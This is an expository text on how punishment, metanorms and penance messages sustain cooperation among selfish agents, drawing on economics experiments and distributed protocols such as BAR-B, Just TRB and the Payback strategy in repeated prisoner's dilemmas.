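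Suppose a node has four neighbours, each of which independently passes it 70 per cent of the messages. It misses a message only if all four fail to deliver it, or 0.3⁴ = 0.8 per cent of the time. If the node stops forwarding to one neighbour, and only that neighbour retaliates by sending it nothing, it misses 0.3³ = 2.7 per cent. It has cut its forwarding by a quarter and lost about 2 per cent more of the messages. By Vilaça and Rodrigues's formula, even permanent punishment by the victim alone deters this only if a message is worth about 39 times the burden of forwarding it to one neighbour. If the punishment lasts for one stage, the message must be worth about 76 times that burden.

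When all four neighbours cut the node off permanently, the ratio need only exceed 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, the amount of forwarding the node does for each message. Below that, the node does better by leaving the network anyway. Under collective punishment, a node that neglects one neighbour may as well neglect them all, since it expects all its suppliers to punish it either way, so the punishment must outweigh what the node saves by forwarding nothing.

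A victim can punish a defector without accusing it, but only if the victim also supplies the defector and so has something to withhold. For others to punish the defector, accusations must reach its suppliers without going through it, and the suppliers must act on them together.

Vilaça and Rodrigues think it reasonable to assume that nodes will pass accusations on if doing so takes little effort and the resulting punishments hardly affect other nodes. They also suggest that in many real networks it may be enough for a majority of a node's suppliers to cut it off. If three of the four neighbours in the example do so, the node still receives 70 per cent of the messages, down from 99 per cent.

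In the simulations in *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations*, punishment by third parties promoted cooperation better than punishment by victims only in a narrow range, where fines were low and imposing a fine cost slightly less than the fine itself.

In the gossip network, a third party that punishes a defector by refusing to forward messages to it also saves itself effort. It may lose the defector as a supplier, but it still has three others and misses only about 2 per cent more messages. Punishers often have to give up more than this, which gives them a reason to leave punishment to others.

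### Who pays for punishment

Economists often study this problem with a public goods game. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) uses a version in which four players each start a round with 20 units and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally, so each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every player, including the contributor. Afterwards, a player can spend 1 unit to take 3 away from another player.

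If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32. If Ann keeps her 20 units while the others contribute, she earns 44 and they earn 24 each. To make this unprofitable, one of the others has to spend 5 units, which takes 15 from Ann and leaves her with 29. If Ann then starts contributing, each of the other three gains 8 a round, although only one of them paid. Each would therefore like another player to do the punishing. Benefiting from the punishment of defectors while leaving its cost to others is called second-order free-riding.

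A lone punisher in this example recovers the 5 units in the next round, so even a selfish player can gain by punishing, but only if nobody else is about to do it. Henrich and Boyd (2001) report a similar limit from earlier theoretical work. When punishers gain more than they give up, punishment can spread at first, but it never becomes more than moderately common, because cooperators who do not punish get the same benefits while giving up less.

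#### Punishing those who do not punish

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a metanorm, a rule that agents should also punish anyone who sees a defection and lets it pass. In the example, the other players would have to threaten to take more than 5 units from a player who failed to punish Ann. Carrying out that threat requires spending 2 units, and somebody must have a reason to spend them. Each further level of enforcement requires about a third as much spending, because every unit spent removes three from the punished player, but each level needs another to enforce it.

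A protocol can avoid this regress with a single rule that treats failure to punish like any other defection. *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, by Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, presents a model with such a rule. Under the model's norms that sustain costly punishment, an agent that merely refuses to help a bad partner gets a bad label, and only an agent that uses costly punishment against the partner is sure to keep its good label.

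Enforcing a metanorm still requires knowing who failed to punish. When monitoring is private, an agent can claim that it never received the accusation. Disproving this is as hard as proving that a silent machine received a request. Metanorms are therefore easiest to enforce where agents share a record of both defections and punishments.

*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) raises a more basic objection, which is that punishment can also sustain harmful rules. Suppose a rule requires each of four players to destroy 10 of its 20 units every round. If the other three each spend 2 units on punishing anyone who refuses, the refuser loses 18 units to save 10. If they also punish anyone who doesn't join in the punishment, everyone obeys, and everyone is worse off than without the rule. Proofs of misbehaviour would not help,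 since they can show that an agent broke a rule but not that the rule was worth having.

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) found that punishing people who cooperate was widespread. Metanorms can make agents enforce a protocol, but its designers still have to make sure that following it benefits the agents.

#### Making punishment cheap or profitable

If several agents share the work of punishing, each gives up less. Scientific American describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which individuals punish cheats only when enough others are willing to join in. If three players split the 5 units needed to deter Ann, each gives up less than 2. Requiring a quorum also protects innocent agents from a single malicious punisher, much as BAR-B's rule of f + 1 accusers does. But defectors go unpunished whenever too few punishers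 are present.

Another option is to choose punishments that take no extra effort. Refusing service often saves the punisher resources, and sending garbage takes no more resources than sending what was requested. Words alone seem too weak. According to *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, people cooperate less over time when others can only express disapproval than when they can impose costly punishment.

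Paying punishers creates a different problem. In the first experiment of *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, which had 950 participants, one person received $20 and could either keep it all or give half to a second person. In some conditions, a third person could take $5 or $10 from the first, whatever the first had decided. Some of these third parties were paid a bonus for punishing, which made cooperation less stable.

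This may be because a punisher who earns a bonus for each punishment has a reason to punish generous people as well as selfish ones. If the first person expects to lose $10 either way, sharing no longer protects them, and they end up with $10 if they keep the money and nothing if they share it.

Agents that gain from punishing need similar restraint. A backup owner who gets disk space back by calling a partner a cheat has a motive to accuse falsely. A reward is safer if it depends on proof of misbehaviour that the punisher cannot forge. This requirement rules out rewards for punishing offences such as silence and laziness, which often leave no proof.

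#### Paying into a fund

Agents can also finance punishment in advance by each paying a fee into a fund before the round begins, whether or not anyone then defects. *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* explains the main advantage, which is that prepayment exposes second-order free-riders, the agents who leave others to pay for punishment. When individuals do the punishing, these free-riders are hard to tell apart from everyone else if nobody defects. With a fund, the list of payments shows who has not contributed, and the fund can be used to punish them too.

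The same paper applies prepayment to the work of judging others' reputations. An agent that uses the labels "good" and "bad" without helping to work them out is also a free-rider, and if such agents take over, nobody maintains the labels.

A fund costs money even when nobody defects, but punishment by individuals doesn't. If each of the four players in the example paid 1 unit a round, the group would spend 4 units in every round without a defection. Punishing Ann once destroys 20 units, 5 from the punisher and 15 from her, which is as much as the fund would use in five such rounds. The fund is therefore better suited to groups in which defections are common. Somebody also has to hold the money and decide whom to punish, so the agents must trust the kind of institution they were trying to do without.

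### When punishment costs more than it saves

A punishment can increase cooperation and still leave the group worse off. In Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak's model, agents meet in random pairs, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can help, do nothing, or give up some of its own payoff to harm the recipient. Everyone else then labels the donor good or bad, and with some probability they all adopt the wrong label. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked all 576 combinations of 64 social norms and nine rules of action. Only two of the nine rules could sustain cooperation. Donors help good recipients under both rules, but they refuse to help bad recipients under one and harm them under the other.

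In the worked example, a donor who helps loses 1 and the recipient gains 2. A donor who punishes loses 0.5 and the recipient loses 2. Let e be the chance of a wrong label. Since everyone follows the rule, every bad label is a mistake, and a share e of the population has one.

- If agents refuse to help those with bad labels, each meeting produces an average net gain of 1 − e. A good label is worth 2 to its holder, and this is enough to motivate helping if e is below 25 per cent.
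- If agents punish instead, each mistaken label destroys 2.5, so the average net gain is (1 − e) − 2.5e = 1 − 3.5e. A good label is now worth 4, because it brings help and prevents harm. Cooperation can therefore survive with less accurate labels, but it is better than mutual defection only if e is below about 28.6 per cent.

When 10 per cent of labels are wrong, refusal yields 0.9 and punishment only 0.65. Costly punishment is the best choice only when between 25 and 28.6 per cent of labels are wrong, and even then it yields at most 0.125. If each punishment takes 2.5 or more from the recipient, there is no such range, because the harm to innocent agents outweighs the gains from cooperation.

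The calculation assumes that agents always agree about labels, even wrong ones. Ohtsuki and colleagues also simulated agents with private opinions, and their results held if the agents compared opinions often enough. A group can be stuck with an inefficient norm for a long time, so the model does not imply that populations will avoid costly punishment.

#### The experiment behind "Winners don't punish"

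In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues tested costly punishment on 104 people in a computer laboratory at Harvard. Pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a 75 per cent chance of another round after each one, and then moved on to new partners. Cooperating meant paying 1 unit to give the partner 2 or 3, depending on the version. Defecting meant taking 1 from the partner. In half of the sessions, players could also pay 1 to make the partner lose 4.

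| | Partner receives 2 | Partner receives 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation without the punishment option | 21.2% of moves | 43.0% of moves |
| Cooperation with the punishment option | 52.4% | 59.7% |
| Punishment, when available | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Cooperation rose in both versions, but average payoffs did not change significantly, because each punishment destroyed 5 units while each act of cooperation created only 1 or 2. The percentages in the table give an average payoff per round of about 0.21 without punishment and 0.14 with it in the first version, and 0.86 without and 0.90 with it in the second.

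People who punished more earned less. In the first version, the five highest earners never punished. Successful players usually responded to a defection by defecting, while less successful ones tended to punish. Dreber and colleagues argue that bad luck in meeting defectors does not fully explain the difference in earnings, because players also differed in how they responded to a defection.

The result may not extend beyond pairs. *When Punishment Pays* objects that two players don't need costly punishment, since tit for tat already retaliates against the right person. In a larger group, a player who stops contributing to a common pot hurts everyone, including those who cooperated. Costly punishment can then help because it targets the defector. The experiment also made players choose between punishing and cooperating in the same round, whereas most studies let them punish afterwards.

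Much of the cooperation among networked agents is exchange between pairs, so an agent can refuse one partner without harming the others. The case for costly punishment is stronger when agents share a resource and cannot exclude individuals from it.

Giving one player in a pair more power does not seem to increase cooperation. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) matched strong players with weak ones in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Adding punishment had no further benefit and sometimes made the punished player more likely to defect and retaliate.

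#### Whether more time changes the balance

Most of the early experiments were short, which may have made punishment look worse than it is. Players punish most while they are establishing what they will tolerate, and the benefits come later. Simon Gächter and colleagues tested this in 2008 with public goods games lasting 50 rounds. Bryner reported in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* that groups that could punish contributed more and earned much more than groups that could not. Once free-riders knew that others would punish them, the threat was usually enough to deter them.

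Engelmann and Nikiforakis repeated the test over 30 rounds and added a version closer to everyday life. They divided 120 students into 30 groups of four, with ten groups in each version. In the standard version, players could punish once per round, and their identification numbers changed between rounds so that nobody could take revenge later. In the "rich" version, players kept their numbers, saw who had punished whom, and could respond with further punishment for as long as anyone continued and could still afford it. This allowed them to punish non-punishers, as a metanorm requires, but also to retaliate.

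| | No punishment | Standard punishment | Rich punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, all rounds | 5.17 | 13.54 | 12.63 |
| Average earnings, rounds 16–30 | 22.67 | 27.69 | 24.34 |

Engelmann and Nikiforakis found that standard punishment significantly raised earnings in the second half, which supports the argument about long horizons. With rich punishment, players contributed nearly as much, but some got into feuds, and spending on punishment did not fall over time. Their earnings were not significantly different from those of players who could not punish. The difference between standard and rich punishment was also not significant. The experiment had only ten groups in each version, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from rich punishment.

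Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can usually retaliate, so the rich version is probably the better guide to what they would face. A protocol can reduce the risk of feuds by stating exactly when a punishment is due and when it ends, so that agents don't mistake the punishment for a new offence.

The amount of punishment matters as well. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) studied groups in which punishment had lasting effects, and few sustained cooperation. When players punished low contributions heavily in the first round, the targets often retaliated at once, and the group did badly in the long run. Groups that never punished also did badly, because free-riding spread. In the successful groups, players punished cautiously and the people they punished did not retaliate.

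Refusal and costly punishment can also work together. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* reviews experiments in which people could withhold help from those with bad reputations. These people used costly punishment much less, and mostly against free-riders, whom they punished more severely than before. Their groups cooperated more efficiently, and people who were given the choice preferred to have both options.

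## Penance messages: making an agent pay to stay in the system

Punishing a defector often leaves the punisher worse off, so each agent would rather let another do it. Penance puts the burden on the accused instead. In distributed systems, the accused usually has to send a long message with no useful content, which uses up its bandwidth. The other agents only have to wait. If the message arrives, they carry on as before, and if it doesn't, they stop dealing with the accused.

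Penance suits offences that nobody can prove. A machine that answers late may be saving itself work, or it may have a slow connection. Expelling every late machine would remove honest members, but if lateness had no penalty, selfish machines would be late whenever it benefited them. An honest machine can bear an occasional penance, while a machine that is late on purpose loses more than it gains.

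### BAR-B: paying for lateness

When a sender in BAR-B is too slow with its command, the other members send timeout messages, which put a new leader in charge of finishing the round. The prototype waits 10 seconds before the first timeout and longer before each one after that.

A member that owes a timeout message has a reason to stall, because if the group reaches a decision in the meantime, the member no longer has to send the message or work through another leader's turn. A newly elected leader can also gain by waiting, since news of a decision would let it skip its normal duties. Message queues don't prevent stalling because they only ensure that a message comes eventually. Aiyer and colleagues therefore added a penance to discourage it.

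1. Each machine keeps an untimely vector, which is a list with one count for every other member. A new leader adds one to a member's count if that member's timeout message arrives much earlier or later than the leader's own clock says it should. The other members add one to a leader's count if it finishes its turn too late.
2. When a machine's turn as sender comes, it publishes its vector along with the command it proposes.
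3. If the group accepts the proposal, every machine with a count above zero must send a penance message to all members except the sender. The length of the message is the count multiplied by a fixed unit.
4. Those members send the machine nothing more until a penance of the right length arrives.
5. The sender resets its counts to zero.

If the proposal fails, nobody owes a penance yet, and the sender keeps its counts for its next turn.

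Each penance message must take enough work that a machine expects to lose by stalling. Suppose that a delay has an even chance of saving a machine 4 units of work and raises its chance of a penance by 10 percentage points. The delay saves 2 units on average, so the whole penance must take more than 20 units. In a group of 11, the machine sends nine copies of the message, so each copy must take more than about 2.2 units. The right size therefore depends on how much work a delay saves on average and how reliably others notice it, not on how much harm it causes.

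Sending a timeout message early doesn't save any work, so the penance for earliness is mostly a safeguard. *Rationality-proof consensus* (2018) describes a later protocol with a simpler approach, in which the next leader rejects a timeout message that arrives too soon. A member therefore does best to send the message at the earliest time the leader is sure to accept it. This relies on an assumption about how fast members' clocks run.

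### Why the sender receives no penance

Receiving a long message also uses bandwidth, which BAR-B counts as a loss to the machine. If the sender had to download the penances that its own vector triggered, it could save bandwidth by publishing a vector of zeros. Aiyer and colleagues excuse the sender from this download, so it loses nothing by reporting honestly. It also has no reason to add false charges, because it gains nothing from other machines' penances. The sender is therefore indifferent between honest and false reports, and BAR-B assumes that indifferent agents follow the protocol.

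This arrangement burdens the other members. In a group of 11, each charge makes nine machines download a useless message, although they had no influence over the vector.

A Byzantine machine may charge innocent machines anyway. Aiyer and colleagues say that the extra work this causes is bounded, but they don't give a formula. Part of the limit comes from rotation, because a machine can publish charges only when it is the sender. With 11 members, 3 of them Byzantine, at most 3 rounds in every 11 can carry malicious charges. Rotation doesn't limit the size of those charges, so an implementation also needs a ceiling on the counts. An innocent machine will still do the extra work, because it would lose contact with nearly the whole group if it refused.

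### Just TRB: paying for every lost friend

Penance can also stop agents from cutting off their partners to send fewer messages. *BAR Primer* (Clement, Li and colleagues, 2008) uses it this way in Just TRB, a protocol for terminating reliable broadcast (TRB). In this task, a leader sends a value to a group, and all non-Byzantine members must reach the same result, which is either the leader's value or a verdict that the leader is faulty. The group repeats the task indefinitely, with a new leader each time.

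A classic protocol by Dolev and Strong solves this problem in f + 1 rounds, where f is the maximum number of Byzantine agents. An agent that receives a value signs it and passes it to everyone who has not yet signed it. Clement and colleagues show that a selfish agent can do less work by only making sure that f + 1 others have the value, because at least one of them is not Byzantine and will pass it on to the rest.

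One lazy agent does no harm, but if all the rational agents are lazy, the protocol can fail. Suppose A, B and C are rational, and D and E are Byzantine. A, the leader, sends its value only to B, D and E. B forwards it only to D and E, who do nothing. A and B accept the value, but C never receives it and concludes that the leader is faulty. *Who Needs Consensus?* (2021) describes the same temptation in Hearsay, a payment system where agents might not forward messages if they think the rest of the network will. Hearsay's broadcast protocol uses retaliation to deter this.

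Just TRB makes laziness visible by requiring every agent to send exactly two value messages to each of its friends in each broadcast. An agent with fewer than two real values to pass on makes up the number with dummy messages in the last round. Sending a dummy message takes as much work as sending a real one, so an agent saves no work by pretending that it has heard nothing.

#### Friends, ex-friends and enemies

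All agents begin as friends. If A fails to send B a message that the pattern requires, A becomes B's ex-friend, and B never sends A anything again.

An ex-friend becomes an agent's enemy when it leads a broadcast and sends the agent nothing in the first round, which causes the agent extra work. So once B shuns A, B becomes A's enemy the next time B leads. From then on, A must send a penance to each of its remaining friends whenever B leads.

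A's friends can tell that A owes a penance without knowing who was at fault. An agent that receives a value from the leader in round 1 must pass it on in round 2, and it can't fake this message because the message needs the leader's signature. If A passes on nothing in round 2, the leader evidently sent it nothing, so A owes a penance. After that, A's friends expect a penance every time B leads, and any friend that doesn't get one shuns A as well.

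A must send penance messages whether or not it deserved to be shunned, even if B is Byzantine and cut A off for no reason. The victim of a real defection may have to send them too. Once A and B are shunning each other, A sends B nothing when A leads a broadcast, so B must send penance messages to its own friends.

#### Setting the price

Without penance, an agent could save bandwidth by dropping a few friends. Clement and colleagues set the price of a penance so that this saving disappears. Let n be the number of agents and γ the cost of one value message. In n consecutive broadcasts, each agent leads once. An agent with x friends and y enemies sends each friend 2n value messages, plus one penance for each of the y broadcasts that an enemy leads. Its total cost, the "cost of friendship", is

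C(x, y) = x(yκ_y + 2nγ),

where κ_y is the cost of sending one penance to one friend when the agent has y enemies.

Suppose that an agent has t − 1 enemies and everyone else is its friend. If it drops one more friend, it will have t enemies and n − t − 1 friends. To remove any gain from this, its total cost must stay the same:

(n − t − 1)(tκ_t + 2nγ) = (n − t)((t − 1)κ_(t−1) + 2nγ).

Solving for κ_t gives the price rule in Just TRB:

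κ_t = [(n − t)(t − 1)κ_(t−1) + 2nγ] / [t(n − t − 1)].

This simplifies to κ_t = 2nγ/(n − t − 1), so the price is inversely proportional to the number of friends left. The table gives the costs over five broadcasts in a group of five, with γ = 1.

| Friends | Enemies | One penance (κ) | All value messages | All penances | Total, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | – | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.33 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
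| 2 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

If A drops B, it saves two messages in each of the five broadcasts, or 10 units in total. But when B leads, A must send a penance of 3.33 units to each of its three remaining friends, which also comes to 10. If A then drops C as well, it must send each of its two remaining friends 5 units in two broadcasts, instead of 3.33 in one. Each penance states how many enemies the agent has, and its friends check this number against the leaders for which it has already sent penances, so an agent can't reduce its penance by hiding an enemy.

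An earlier protocol, from *BAR Games* by Clement, Napper and colleagues, used shunning and dummy messages but no penance. It relied on the risk of a failed broadcast to keep agents from shunning each other. If one honest agent shuns another, a Byzantine agent may be able to make the group disagree, and then nobody benefits. Just TRB penalizes an agent for each friend it loses, so the deterrent doesn't depend on a disagreement actually occurring.

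#### When the protocol is worth following

An agent could still drop everyone. It would then send no messages and pay no penances, but it would lose nearly all the benefit of the broadcasts. Let w be what an agent gains from each successful broadcast, and b the extra gain when the group accepts its own value. Clement and colleagues prove that following Just TRB is an equilibrium if

b + (n − 1)w ≥ C(n − f − 1, f).

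The left side has n − 1 because an agent with no friends can still gain w when it leads. The agent sends nothing, everybody agrees that it is faulty, and that agreement counts as a successful broadcast. In the group of five, the condition is b + 4w ≥ 40. If an agent gains nothing extra from its own proposals, each broadcast must be worth at least ten value messages to it.

The proof assumes that agents plan for the worst that Byzantine members could do to them. In this case, the worst is that all f Byzantine members follow the protocol with everyone else but shun this one agent. They shun it whatever it does, and further deviations can't reduce its costs unless it gives up the service entirely.

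The penances exactly offset what an agent saves by dropping a friend. The agent is therefore indifferent between keeping the friend and dropping it, and the protocol relies on indifferent agents to cooperate. The proof also compares long-run averages, so the timing of costs doesn't affect the result. An agent that discounts the future could gain by dropping B just after B's turn as leader, because the savings begin at once and the first penance comes four broadcasts later. With a discount factor δ of 0.99 per broadcast, the savings on value messages have a present value of 200 and the penances about 196. Penances about 2 per cent larger would remove the gain, but agents would then face a larger penalty whenever a Byzantine member shunned them. Clement and colleagues warn that different assumptions about costs, benefits or expectations could leave the protocol unable to cope with selfish agents.

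In Just TRB, penance lets an agent keep its remaining friends, but it never repairs a lost friendship. B will go on shunning A however many penance messages A sends, and A must keep sending them forever. Clement and colleagues state that an agent cannot make amends.

### Paying off an accusation

In the protocol that Vilaça and Rodrigues designed for valuable exchanges, a penance lets an agent proceed to the next exchange. When two agents meet, each holding reports on the last ρ rounds, they go through three phases.

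1. They exchange reports, and each tells the other how many accusations it holds against it.
2. Each sends one penance message for every accusation against itself. If B holds two accusations against A, and A holds none against B, then A sends two penances and B sends none.
3. They exchange values, but only if both have sent everything that the first two phases require.

If an agent refuses to pay, it doesn't get its partner's value. If it pays but then withholds its own value in the last phase, it saves at most 1, the cost of sending the value, and its partner accuses it again.

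#### How large the penance must be

Sending a penance costs π. It must be large enough to deter defection, yet an agent must still prefer paying its debts to missing the exchange. These requirements lead to two conditions:

π > n and β > 1 + α + ρπ.

The first condition is necessary because an accusation doesn't show how many partners an agent defected against in that round. An agent could defect against all of them at once and face only one accusation, so the penance has to outweigh a gain of up to n. The penance may also come late, but because the network allows timely punishments, somebody will demand it within ρ rounds. Deterrence therefore requires δ^ρ · π to be at least n.

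The second condition compares β, what the partner's value is worth to an agent, with the most the agent might have to give up to get it. That maximum is the sum of 1 for sending its own value, α for receiving, and a penance for each of the last ρ rounds.

With 10 agents, ρ = 3, π = 11 and α = 0, the value must be more than 1 + 3 × 11 = 34 times the cost of sending a message. The discount factor must satisfy 11δ³ ≥ 10, so δ must be at least about 0.969. The table shows the effect of a larger penance, slower news or a bigger group.

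| Agents (n) | Delay limit (ρ) | Penance (π) | Smallest δ | β must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11 | 0.969 | 34 |
| 10 | 3 | 20 | 0.794 | 61 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 0.991 | 111 |
| 100 | 20 | 101 | 0.9995 | 2,021 |

A larger penance deters less patient agents but makes a bad record harder to clear, so an exchange must be worth more to justify the penance. In the last row, few exchanges would be worth enough.

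#### Sending the value first and the key last

These demands are so high because an agent can withhold the whole value after the penances end. Vilaça and Rodrigues relax them with delaying gratification, a technique from earlier work on gossip.

1. The partners exchange their reports along with the values, which they have encrypted.
2. Each sends the penances it owes.
3. They exchange the keys that unlock the values.

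If either partner leaves something out in the first two phases, the other sends nothing more. By the last phase, both have already used most of the bandwidth the exchange requires, but neither can yet decrypt what it has received. An agent that defects now saves only the bandwidth needed to send a short key. Sending encrypted garbage of the same size instead of the value would have used just as much bandwidth.

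Let k be the cost of sending a key, where sending a value costs 1. Defecting against everyone now saves at most nk, so a much smaller penance is enough, and the value only has to be worth more than 1 + nρk. If a key costs a thousandth as much as a value and penances are as small as the conditions allow, this requirement falls from 31 to 1.03 for n = 10 and ρ = 3. In the group of 100 with ρ = 20, it falls from over 2,000 to 3.

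Designers can also use some of this slack to deter less patient agents. In the group of 10, a penance of 0.1 is ten times what an agent could save by withholding every key. It works for any δ above about 0.46 and requires the value to be worth only about 1.3. Designers also don't need to know exactly how much agents value what they receive. Vilaça and Rodrigues suggest making the penance longer than a key but shorter than the value.

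This version still assumes that receiving messages uses almost no resources and that partners stay connected through all three phases. If a wireless link fails after the second phase, both agents have sent everything except the part needed to use it.

### Who pays, and for how long

The three protocols make agents pay for different things, and the debts last for different lengths of time.

| | BAR-B | Just TRB | The 2016 exchange |
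|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a penance | The sender's list of untimely machines | A broadcast led by an enemy of the payer | An accusation from the last ρ rounds |
| Who receives it | Everyone except the sender | The payer's remaining friends | Each partner that holds the accusation |
| Cost of one penance | A fixed unit for each recorded delay | κ, which rises with the number of enemies | π |
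| When the debt ends | Once the machine has paid | Never | After ρ rounds |
| Timing | Clocks roughly agree; the group makes progress only while messages arrive promptly | Every message arrives on time | Every message arrives on time |
| Byzantine agents | At most (n − 2)/3 | At most n − 2 | None |

Nobody gains anything from receiving a penance in any of these protocols. The message is filler, and in BAR-B it also burdens the recipients. This waste is useful because an agent that profited from penances would have a reason to make false accusations. But it also means that recipients lose little by waiving a penance, perhaps in return for a bribe.

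#### Honest delays and false accusations

All three protocols sometimes penalize innocent machines. In BAR-B, an honest machine with a slow connection receives the same penalty as one that stalls on purpose. Each member keeps its own counts, so a single slow turn as sender in a group of 11 could lead to ten separate penalties, each requiring nine copies of a penance. Once the machine has sent them, it returns to its earlier standing. Aiyer and colleagues therefore require clocks to agree closely enough that penances don't outweigh the benefits of taking part.

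Just TRB has no such way for agents to reconcile. It assumes that messages always arrive on time, so it treats a missing message as a deviation. If the network lost one, two honest agents would shun each other permanently. Under the price rule, each would still spend a total of 40 in the group of five, because penances would replace the messages that they no longer send each other. The greater danger is that the group could fail to agree. *BAR Games* gives an example with three machines, in which a Byzantine leader sends its value to only one of two honest machines. If that machine is shunning the other, it accepts the value without passing it on, and the other decides that the leader is faulty.

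In the 2016 exchange, a false accusation expires after ρ rounds, but it can cost the accused agent a lot before then. Suppose that all 10 agents meet in every round, ρ = 3 and π = 11, and B falsely accuses A. In the next round only B holds the accusation, so A pays one penance. In the two rounds after that, all nine partners hold it and A pays each of them. The 19 penances cost A 209, while a real defection would have saved it only 1. With delayed keys and a penance of 0.011, the same accusation would cost A about 0.2, a fifth of the cost of sending one value.

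Some later designs aim to avoid penalising honest agents. *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority* (2024) allows a penalty only if there is proof that an agent almost certainly deviated, and requires that the probability of penalising an honest agent be negligible. This standard is reasonable for an offence such as signing two conflicting messages, but it would rule out BAR-B's penances, because lateness leaves no such proof. Using penalties to deter lateness means penalising some honest machines, so the penalties have to be small.

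#### Fixed members and no collusion

An agent owes penance under its name, so penance works only if the agent can't return under a new one. BAR-B relies on its trusted authority to prevent this, while Just TRB and the 2016 exchange assume a fixed set of agents that recognise each other. The size of their penances also depends on the number of agents, so the designers would have to recalculate them if the membership changed.

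The equilibrium proofs consider only agents that deviate alone, and BAR-B counts any that collude as Byzantine. In Just TRB, two colluders are enough to get around the penalties. Suppose A and B agree that each will message the other only to send the value when it leads, once every five broadcasts. Each still hears from the other in round 1 and can pass the value on in round 2, so neither owes a penance and their other friends see nothing unusual. Each spends 31 instead of 40. If A tried this alone, B would shun it.

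Adjusting the penalties is unlikely to solve this problem. Clement and colleagues cite their earlier result that, if communication has a cost, only trivial fault-tolerant systems can withstand both colluding rational agents and Byzantine ones.

Larger penalties also have limits. *SNARE* (2026) analyses coalitions that try to split a consensus group into two conflicting decisions. If k members share a gain of G and each can be penalised at most P, each can get G/k − P, compared with 1 for honest agreement. With a gain of 1,000, 10 members and a cap of 50, each colluder still gets 50 after the full penalty. *SNARE* proves that punishment alone can't prevent such a split if the protocol treats all proposals alike. To be safe, the protocol must also induce enough members to expose the coalition before the second decision goes through.

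## Contrition, compensation and fines: penance as a strategy

In the distributed protocols, a penance message is filler, so nobody gains by receiving it. A defector can also compensate its victim. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it can do this without money or extra messages by cooperating for a round while the victim defects. In the backup example, the cheat stores its partner's files for one round while the partner deletes the cheat's, and then both cooperate again. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022) call this strategy Payback in *It's Payback Time*.

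### One round of repayment

An agent that follows Payback is always in one of three states.

1. **Cooperating.** It starts here, and stays as long as both agents make the same move.
2. **Punishing.** If only its partner defected, it defects until the partner cooperates, then returns to cooperating.
3. **Repaying.** If only it defected, it owes one round of cooperation, whatever its partner does. It then returns to cooperating.

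With the backup payoffs, a defector scores 5 and then 0 while it repays. An agent that never defected would have scored 3 twice. Payback therefore deters defection when

5 + 0 × δ ≤ 3 + 3δ, or δ ≥ 2/3.

The defector must also be willing to repay. If it defects again instead, it scores 1 rather than 0 in that round, but it still owes the repayment and scores 0 rather than 3 in the next. It therefore repays when 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3. Any agent patient enough to be deterred from defecting is also patient enough to repay.

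The victim has no incentive to waive the repayment, because it scores 5 in that round instead of 3. It still ends up worse off than if nobody had defected, because it lost 3 points to the original defection and gains back only 2, a round later.

Permanent retaliation needs only δ ≥ 1/2 in this game. Bigoni and colleagues prove that, if agents never make mistakes, Payback never works at a lower discount factor than permanent retaliation. The two thresholds are equal only when defecting gains an agent as much against a cooperator as against a defector. A longer repayment can narrow the gap. Two rounds deter defection when δ is at least about 0.46, but the defector must wait longer for cooperation to resume, and it accepts the penance only if 3δ² ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.58. A third round would raise that minimum to 0.69.

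Payback does better once agents make mistakes. At δ = 0.9, each owner loses 3.42 in present value from two rounds of mutual defection, or 6.84 for the pair. In a round of repayment, the accused agent's owner loses 2.7 and the other owner gains 1.8, so the pair loses only 0.9. But an agent that profits from being repaid has a motive to make false accusations. Payback avoids this only because both agents see every move and so agree on who owes what.

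Bigoni and colleagues calculated what pairs would earn in an experiment that Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber published in 2012. Each game had an 87.5 per cent chance of continuing after every round, and the computer sometimes reversed a player's move. The table shows each player's expected total in the version where cooperation was most valuable.

| Both players follow | No errors | 1 move in 16 reversed | 1 move in 8 reversed |
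|---|---|---|---|
| Payback | 48 | 42.9 | 38.8 |
| Tit for tat | 48 | 35.2 | 30.6 |
| Permanent retaliation | 48 | 25.7 | 19.6 |

In the version where cooperation was least valuable, permanent retaliation required a continuation probability of 91 per cent, which was higher than the experiment provided, while Payback required 85 per cent.

An estimated 7 to 17 per cent of participants followed Payback, depending on the version. Adding it to the candidate strategies reduced the estimated share of tit for tat to zero in four of the six versions. This is only weak evidence that people think in terms of repayment, because with a shorter list of candidates, Payback and tit for tat fitted the data about equally well, since they prescribe the same move in most situations.

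### Threats that both sides would rather forget

Permanent retaliation is credible in the sense that neither agent gains by abandoning it alone. But after a defection, each agent expects to score 1 a round if retaliation continues, while both would score 3 if they agreed to overlook the defection. If they can talk, they have an incentive to make that agreement. The threat of retaliation does little to deter an agent that expects this.

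*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) therefore proposes a stricter test. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if, after any history, the players would never both gain by switching to what it prescribes after a different history. Permanent retaliation fails this test because both players would prefer to start over after a defection. Under payback, the victim would lose its repayment by starting over, so the equilibrium passes.

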